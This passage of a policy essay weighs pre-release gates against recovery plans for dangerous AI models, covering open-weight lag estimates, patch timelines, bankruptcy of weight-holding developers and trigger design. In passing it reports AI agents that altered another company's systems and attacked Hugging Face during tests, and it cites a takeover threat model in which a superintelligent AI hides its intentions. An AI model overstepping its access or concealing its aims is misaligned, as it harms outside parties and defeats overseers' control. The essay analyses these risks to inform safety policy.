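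Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. By 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, Anthropic had told the maintainers of 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97 (about 6%), according to figures that Openwall (2026) copied from the company's website. Maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 most serious flaws Anthropic had reported, according to a press report reposted on longform.social. Some maintainers, many of whom were already sorting through poor AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

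The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the publicity exceeded the results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objects that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check its figures. Anthropic says it is withholding the details until users have had time to install the patches. That is normal practice and a good reason, but outsiders have to take much of the programme's success on trust. The figures are also early. Many maintainers had known about the flaws for only a few weeks by then, so the share they eventually fixed is probably much higher than 6%.

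GLM-5.3 appeared a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and its weights were released about two weeks later. Fasano and colleagues say the programme gave defenders a head start that has now ended.

### How long is the lead time?

The lead time is the period between when a capability appears in a restricted model and when it appears in one that anyone can download. Several organisations have estimated it by finding the closed model that an open-weight model roughly matches and counting the months between their releases.

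Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into an index of general ability. In October 2025 it used this index to estimate that open-weight models had trailed the best models by about three months on average. A year earlier, using individual tests, it had found gaps of 5 to 22 months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated company networks, which requires planning and carrying out dozens of steps in order. The main simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, and in the simulation it matched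 one released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

CAISI, its American counterpart, measures models' overall ability as well as their hacking ability. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models overall, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 was comparable overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and comparable in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

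| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of leading models, to 2025 | General ability | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 4 months | CAISI |

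A single figure can hide large differences between tasks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the Chrome component that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Yet it completed an entire simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two best closed models. The simulation has no active defenders, so none of these results shows how a model would do against a well-protected company.

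AISI thinks it may slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warned that no one could tell from past gaps whether open models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 appeared roughly a month after that warning, and CAISI again put the gap at about four months.

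### Is that enough time to fix software?

Defending software requires somebody to find the flaw, the software's maker to write and test a patch, and users to install it. AI models have made finding flaws much faster. Researchers who report a flaw commonly give the maker 90 days to patch it before they publish the details.

Installing patches can take even longer. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches examined flaws that the US government had listed as already under attack. After a patch became available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the affected systems, and about 8% remained unfixed after a year.

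These figures give a rough test of a four-month lead. Suppose a Glasswing partner found a flaw on 7 April, the maker took the full 90 days to produce a patch, and half of users installed it within another 55 days, for a total of 145. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about 143 days after 7 April. About half the affected systems would still have had the flaw at that point, and for a flaw found in June, the patch itself would not have been ready. The real delay could be longer, because organisations tend to patch faster when attackers are already using a flaw.

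Some software is fixed and updated much faster than this. Google can update most copies of Chrome within days, and software makers often fix serious flaws in much less than 90 days. AI models can also write and test patches. Speeding up fixes and updates could do more for defence than finding another 10,000 flaws, since Anthropic identified the human work of checking reports and fixing flaws as the bottleneck.

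Publishing a patch also carries a risk. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack people who haven't updated. AI models make this comparison quicker. Chmura expects this to increase attacks on known but unpatched flaws, the kind WannaCry exploited.

### Is it enough time for biology?

A vaccine takes longer, and most of the work can't begin until there is a pathogen to work on. Defenders with early access to a hacking model can find many of the flaws that attackers would later find, but early access to a model that is good at biology would not show them which pathogen an attacker might choose.

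The development of COVID-19 vaccines is an example of a very fast response. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on 10 January 2020, after people had been falling ill for at least a month. The first volunteer received an experimental vaccine on 16 March. Britain authorised a vaccine for general use on 2 December, 327 days after scientists published the sequence. Manufacture and distribution took much longer. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

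The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time from sequencing a pathogen to having a vaccine to 100 days. That would save many lives, but the pathogen would still spread for more than three months before the first doses were ready, and factories would then have to make billions more.

A lead time of four to eight months is therefore useful in biology mainly for general precautions. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, laboratories can test sewage for unfamiliar pathogens, and hospitals can stockpile protective equipment. Most countries would need years to put these measures in place. But the measures also work against natural epidemics, so governments have a reason to pay for them whatever they think of AI.

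### Do open weights help defenders?

Defenders can also download released weights, and Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in depended on them. According to CBS News, more than 70 companies argued in a letter that month that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use, and that open models let more people find and fix flaws.

Open models are also cheap. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most small companies and volunteer maintainers of open-source software could not get into Project Glasswing, but they could afford to test their software regularly at open-model prices.

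Attackers benefit from the same prices. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in reply that open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as to make them easier. Anthropic and several signatories have a commercial interest in this dispute.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from an AI model depends on how quickly each can use what it finds. An attacker needs one flaw that works on some of its targets, while a defender has to fix the flaw and then wait for everyone else to install the patch. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker can usually act first. Defenders do better if they have the model several months before attackers do. This supports the policy that did best in Commey's model, early access for defenders followed by publication, although small organisations outside the early programme would also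 have to wait.

### Adaptation

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls such periods "adaptation buffers". In her essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that trying to stop a dangerous capability from spreading will not work for long. The first developer to reach a capability spends an enormous amount on computing, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. To keep others from catching up, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller companies and increasingly ordinary computers. Toner would rather accept that the capability will spread and use the delay to prepare.

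*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, makes a related argument. It distinguishes changing what AI systems can do or who can use them from reducing the harm that follows once people have a given capability. Changing capabilities or access becomes harder as more developers can build such systems, and it often blocks useful applications along with dangerous ones.

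Bernardi and colleagues describe three ways of adapting: avoiding the harmful use, defending against it, and remedying its effects. If a model helps criminals write convincing fraudulent emails, the police can prosecute the senders, email companies can filter the messages, and banks can refund the victims. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend that governments keep assessing new risks and adjusting their responses, because nobody can foresee every use of a new capability.

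Neither argument makes restrictions pointless. Defenders had four months to work with Mythos Preview only because Anthropic had restricted it. Lawfare goes further than Toner, calling the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and urging governments to concentrate on security instead. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, more plausibly recommends combining technical safeguards with preparation.

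An adaptation buffer also helps only if somebody notices that it has begun. Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, but if a developer kept quiet about a similar model, defenders would have no warning until the capability appeared in public. The people who receive a warning are also often not the ones who have to act on it. Anthropic can report a flaw to the maintainers of an open-source project, but a hospital that runs the software may have no one responsible for installing the patch.

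## How should a developer divide its effort between gates and recovery?

A developer has a limited number of engineers, and those who test a model before release can't spend the same week rehearsing an emergency shutdown or helping hospitals install patches. People who write about AI risk disagree over which of these jobs should come first, partly because they dispute facts such as how often gates fail, and partly because they have different disasters in mind.

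### Prevention first

One view is that developers should put prevention first whenever a step cannot be reversed. Until a developer publishes its weights, it can prevent the harm by not publishing them. Afterwards, thousands of software makers, hospitals and governments each have to guard against it, and an attacker may need only one of them to fail.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, starts from a similar premise in its model legislation, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The legislation describes harm too large for any victim, insurer or business using the AI model to absorb. It would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophes, so they would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care. If the harm were that large, victims would never collect in full, and the law would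 help mainly by making developers more careful beforehand.

One objection is that nobody can foresee every disaster. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted that if the slightest error could cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the dangers they could not recover from. But they warned that the list of possible dangers is endless, and that a society could use up its resources guarding against ones that never happen.

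This warning applies less to model weights than to public policy in general. Possible disasters may be endless, but a developer takes only a few irreversible steps with its weights, such as publishing them or giving a copy to a partner. It can add a check before each step without imagining every misuse, although it must still decide which abilities to test for.

A harder objection is that even a perfect gate stops only the developer that uses it. A rival may publish a similar model anyway.

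### Preparing for gates that fail

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies implicitly assume that prevention will succeed. The policies describe which test results would make a company tighten its own safeguards. But companies, cloud providers and governments have no agreed way to raise an alarm together, and none of them knows how the others would respond. Mengesha also says the policies include firm commitments to halt, but this is no longer true of Anthropic, which dropped its unconditional pledge in February 2026.

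Mengesha concedes that prevention still deserves the most investment where human survival is at stake, but asks where additional effort would do the most good. The answer depends on what other developers do. Suppose a developer's gate misses a dangerous model 5% of the time, and outside defences then fail 40% of the time. The chance of harm is 5% × 40%, or 2%. Suppose also that the developer can afford either to halve its gate's misses or to reduce the failure rate of outside defences to 36%. It should improve the gate, because that would cut the risk to 1%, while improving outside defences would cut it only to 1.8%.

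Now suppose an equally dangerous model also has an independent 20% chance of becoming public through a rival or a thief. The chance that at least one model becomes public is 24%, and the chance of harm is 9.6%. Halving the developer's own misses reduces the chance of harm to 8.8%, while improving the defences reduces it to 8.6%. These numbers are invented, but they show why gates lose value when others can release an equally dangerous model, while defences work no matter who released it.

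Developers still have little reason to pay for those defences. Mengesha points out that everyone would benefit, while the costs would fall on whoever slowed down or kept emergency staff on standby. A company might therefore neglect outside defences even where they do more good than another round of testing.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, government agencies and the operators of power grids and similar systems would each record what would make them act, what they would then do, and what resources they had set aside. Some might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. A reviewer could notice, for example, that four developers were counting on the same cloud company to shut down accounts within an hour.

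A weakness of the proposal, which Mengesha acknowledges, is that organisations might file detailed plans they can't or won't carry out. Bank plans showed the same weakness in 2023, when the Swiss authorities had a finished plan for Credit Suisse but chose something else.

### Does resilience work when nobody can recover?

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case against relying on prevention, which he called anticipation. He thought the better strategy was usually resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear and to learn from them.

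Wildavsky's main reason for favouring resilience was that anticipation requires so much knowledge. His *Anticipation Versus Resilience* says resilience is inferior only under strict conditions: "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated". Resilience instead needs resources useful against many dangers, and Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety* mentions wealth, knowledge, energy, communication and capable organisations.

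This argument works well for most hacking, because attacks happen every day, each one usually does limited damage, and defenders learn from them. A company with good backups will recover from an attack that nobody predicted. But the argument fails for existential disasters because, as Bostrom argued, nobody would be left to learn from the error. It also weakens for a severe epidemic, because the survivors would learn only after other people had died.

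Wildavsky also thought that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. *Searching for (AI) Safety*, a 2024 post from the American think tank AEI, applies this to AI and concludes that open-source models are a cornerstone of safety. Silicon Valley Bank's failure fits the idea fairly well, because regulators elsewhere changed their rules after it. But regulators had to guarantee deposits to keep the failure from spreading. If a developer publishes a dangerous model by mistake, the danger spreads to every country where people download it, and no authority can contain it with a similar guarantee.

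According to the publisher's summary of his book, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Astral Codex Ten takes a similar view, favoring action in advance only where waiting for a first small disaster would be too late. It includes a takeover by superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* also considers superintelligent AI less suited to a resilience approach.

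A release gate also requires less foresight than Wildavsky's conditions suggest. The developer mainly has to find out what the model can do. It doesn't have to know who would misuse the model or when, and it already knows how to respond, which is to withhold the weights. Hosting the model before releasing its weights is close to the trial and error that Wildavsky recommended, because the developer can still correct many of the mistakes it finds.

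### What heavy gates could cost

Supporters of open release think strict gates would do more harm than good. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter of 24 July, by 3 August. The letter concedes that a developer cannot control released weights, but argues that closed models are not inherently safe either, since they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves a few providers in control of critical technology.

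Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them. But Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed too, although they offer mostly closed models.

The letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is reasonable for harms that people can repair, but if a model could help start an epidemic, the harm might not be demonstrated until an epidemic had begun.

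AI Frontiers adds that strict rules burden open developers most, because a company that hosts its own model can satisfy a regulator by controlling access. It favors spreading the work of prevention, for example by having banks block suspicious payments and suppliers control the materials for weapons. As evidence of what openness makes possible, it reports that by August 2025 people had shared over 38,000 adapted versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These counts show that people value open models, but they don't measure what people would lose if a gate stopped only the few most dangerous ones.

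Even AI Frontiers accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and a written account of the decision. It disagrees with supporters of gates mainly about what should happen when a model does badly in those evaluations.

The Trump administration's voluntary review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants them included and wants a ban on models that fail. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and he sees no reason why publishing them should mean less rigorous testing. If anything, version 1.2 needs a stricter test, since Meta could not withdraw it after release.

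He is less convincing on how to enforce a ban after publication. He argues that the government could reach Hugging Face and the cloud companies, and that driving dangerous models underground would make them unattractive to ordinary users. That is probably true, but ordinary users are not the main worry. A ban would work much better if it applied before the weights were public.

The fear of concentrated power is still a good reason to limit what gates can do. If established companies ran a gate with no deadline and no appeal, it could protect their business more than the public. A gate with published criteria that lets most models through within weeks would leave plenty of competition.

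### Where would a recovery plan work?

The five assumptions behind bank recovery help show which protection can work in a given emergency. In the table, developers rely on a recovery plan only where they still have control.

| Scenario | Can money cover it? | Can anyone repair it? | Does the developer have control? | Is there time? | Can someone take over? | What carries the load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
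| A hosted model misbehaves | Usually | Usually | Yes | Usually | Yes, an earlier model | Recovery plan |
| A hosted service fails | Usually | Mostly | Mostly | Hours | Often, a rival service | Recovery plan |
| A developer becomes insolvent while holding dangerous weights | If it set money aside | No harm yet | Yes, while the guards stay | Weeks or months | A few buyers | Recovery plan, with a gate before any sale |
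| A thief steals weights | Doubtful | Not the loss of secrecy | No | Unknown | No | Security beforehand, outside defence afterwards |
| A published model later proves dangerous | Doubtful | Depends on the harm | No | Perhaps months | No | Gate beforehand, outside defence afterwards |
| Mass harm has occurred | No | No | Rarely | Only to limit it | Governments, in part | Gate beforehand, outside defence afterwards |

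In April 2025, OpenAI dealt with a faulty version of GPT-4o by replacing it with an earlier one. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to such incidents, warns that withdrawing a model can break customers' products and drive them to competitors. It suggests keeping a substitute ready and writing contracts that let the developer restrict access. Neither measure would help if the model had already given someone instructions for a weapon.

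An outage harms people who depend on the service. A hospital that relies on a hosted model needs a replacement within hours, so the developer and the hospital should both test one in advance. This resembles a bank's duty to keep payments running.

After a theft, a recovery plan can still help the developer find out how the thief got in and warn the government. That protects the next model but not the stolen one. Once mass harm has occurred, a plan that keeps the developer in business does very little for the victims, who depend on hospitals and emergency services.

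### Who gets the weights of a bankrupt developer?

Bank-style planning transfers best to a developer that runs out of money while it still holds dangerous weights. Nothing irreversible has happened yet, and the company can usually see the problem months ahead. Like a failing bank, it needs cash, staff who stay, and somebody to take over.

When an American company files for bankruptcy, almost everything it owns goes into an estate, which is used to pay creditors. Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that an AI company's estate is hard to define because the company's own code and data may be combined with parts it licenses from others. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues note that a company that fine-tuned somebody else's model often controls the resulting files. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* counts such fine-tuned weights among a failed company's most valuable assets.

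These are lawyers' guides to ownership and value. Published proposals for guarding dangerous weights during a bankruptcy are hard to find, so the closest guidance comes from other industries.

Guarding the weights is the most urgent job. Security staff may leave once they doubt they will get paid, and a cloud company holding copies may stop providing service if nobody pays the bill. The Financial Stability Board requires banks to arrange for key contracts to continue if the bank fails, and American nuclear plant owners must set aside money to dismantle their reactors. A developer could do both. If guarding the weights cost $3m a month, $54m in a separate trust would pay for a year and a half.

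An American bankruptcy court can then approve a sale of assets free of earlier claims on them. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* describes this as one of the most powerful tools in a bankruptcy. Creditors want the highest price, so they would rarely want the weights published, because nobody pays much for a file that anyone can download. But the highest bidder may have poor security.

Suppose a failed developer owes $1bn and has $200m of other assets. A careless buyer offers $600m for the weights and a careful one offers $400m. Creditors would recover 80% of what they are owed if the careless buyer got the weights, 60% if the careful buyer did, and 20% if the company deleted them. Creditors could reasonably ask the court to stop the deletion, and perhaps the sale to the careful buyer as well.

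The conflict is worse if a disaster caused the bankruptcy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argued that a sudden liability of about $20bn would bankrupt most AI start-ups and leave victims only partly paid. Its company valuations are badly out of date, but smaller developers still could not cover such a liability. The victims would then be creditors, and their compensation might depend on selling the model that had harmed them.

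Courts have dealt with related problems. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the court appointed an ombudsman to examine how a sale would affect customers' privacy. In *Midlantic* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon contaminated property in breach of laws protecting public health. Both cases relied on existing legislation, so neither would help much if no law treated model weights as hazardous.

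Letting bidders inspect the weights before a sale is also risky. The FDIC wants a failing bank to open an online data room to bidders within days. If a developer put its weights in such a room, every bidder could copy them, including those that lost. Bidders should test the model on the seller's machines, and only the winner should receive the weights.

Deleting the weights is the safest outcome if no careful buyer appears, but the company may not get to decide. *A frontier AI company should shut down* predicts that the US government would demand the weights of a large developer that closed, for national security reasons. Deletion could also conflict with a promise to keep old models. Anthropic has committed to preserving weights partly out of concern that AI systems might have interests of their own, according to Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation*.

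This is much easier to settle while the developer is solvent. Its loan agreements could state that weights above a certain danger level may go only to a buyer that meets a security standard, and that a custodian will delete them if no such buyer appears within, say, six months. Lenders would then know the terms at the start and could charge more interest, instead of learning them in court and objecting. The plan could take effect when the developer has six months of cash left, before its security staff start looking for other jobs.

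### Where do the triggers belong?

A trigger protects against an irreversible step only if people can respond before the step happens. If the warning comes on day *w*, the decision takes *d* days, and carrying it out takes *a* days, then the response is complete on day *w* + *d* + *a*, which must be no later than the day of the step.

Banks find this hard because depositors choose when to run. Silicon Valley Bank failed while its supervisors were still preparing to lower its rating.

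A developer chooses when to publish a model's weights, so it can delay publication until it has reviewed any warning signs. Suppose it plans to release a model on day 60, and a worrying result on day 50 needs 15 days of review. If the developer has announced the date and treats it as a promise, the review will end five days after the release, too late to prevent it. The developer can't choose when thieves take the weights, so indicators of weak security have to trigger a response much earlier.

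The most useful indicators therefore come before release. They include how well a deliberately altered version performs, what outside testers find, and whether customers can remove the safeguards through hosted fine-tuning. Counting attacks after release may help with the next model, but does not protect weights that are already public.

Two earlier cases show that developers can lose control at steps other than release. Meta lost practical control of LLaMA when it sent the files to outside researchers, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Developers need triggers before each step that could get out of their control, including risky tests.

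As an exception to the rule, a warning after publication can be valuable if it reaches people who can prevent the harm. For example, hospitals that installed Microsoft's patch before WannaCry were much safer. Such warnings should go to software makers or health authorities, since the developer can do little by itself.

Someone must also have the authority to stop the step, and the developer should choose that person before it sees the result. The FSB rejects automatic responses for banks partly because emergency measures can unsettle markets, but postponing a model's release poses no comparable danger. The developer can therefore set a stricter default, keeping the weights private unless a named person whose pay does not depend on the launch approves the release in writing.

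A board's legal power to stop a release may still count for little if staff and investors oppose the decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and five days later the company agreed to bring him back, after most of its employees had threatened to leave. That dispute was not about releasing a particular model, but a decision to stop a release could meet similar opposition. A developer could make such a decision easier to defend by telling staff and investors in advance what result would lead to it.

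### What do early triggers cost?

The simplest cost is delay, which came to 4 units per period in the release example.

False alarms may be a bigger problem because most models are safe. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches all of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Of its 118 alarms, 98 (83%) would be false. But in the release example, keeping all the flagged models hosted would lower the value of waiting from 15.92 to 15.53, still well above the 10 from releasing at once.

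But people who see five false alarms for every real one may stop taking alarms seriously. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standard. A developer can reduce this problem by treating the first alarm as a reason to run a slower, better test rather than as proof of danger.

A careful developer may also fall behind less careful rivals. Lawfare lists market share and easier access to capital among the possible gains for the first company to market. If customers and investors move to a rival with weaker safeguards, the careful company loses revenue and funding, and the public may be no safer, as the rival calculation showed.

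Agreeing on triggers in advance could reduce this problem. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change, in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a disaster. When they did not know exactly how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. AI developers are in a similar position while each has its own idea of what counts as too dangerous.

Developers could agree on a shared test, and each could promise to hold back any model that fails it as long as the others do the same. This promise is weaker than an unconditional one, but a company under commercial pressure is more likely to keep it. Mengesha objects that an existing condition of this kind, in a policy framework that Anthropic proposed, lets a developer lower its safeguards when another company crosses a danger threshold without them. An agreement could also add safeguards by requiring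 that when one developer finds a dangerous ability, the others test for it before they publish.
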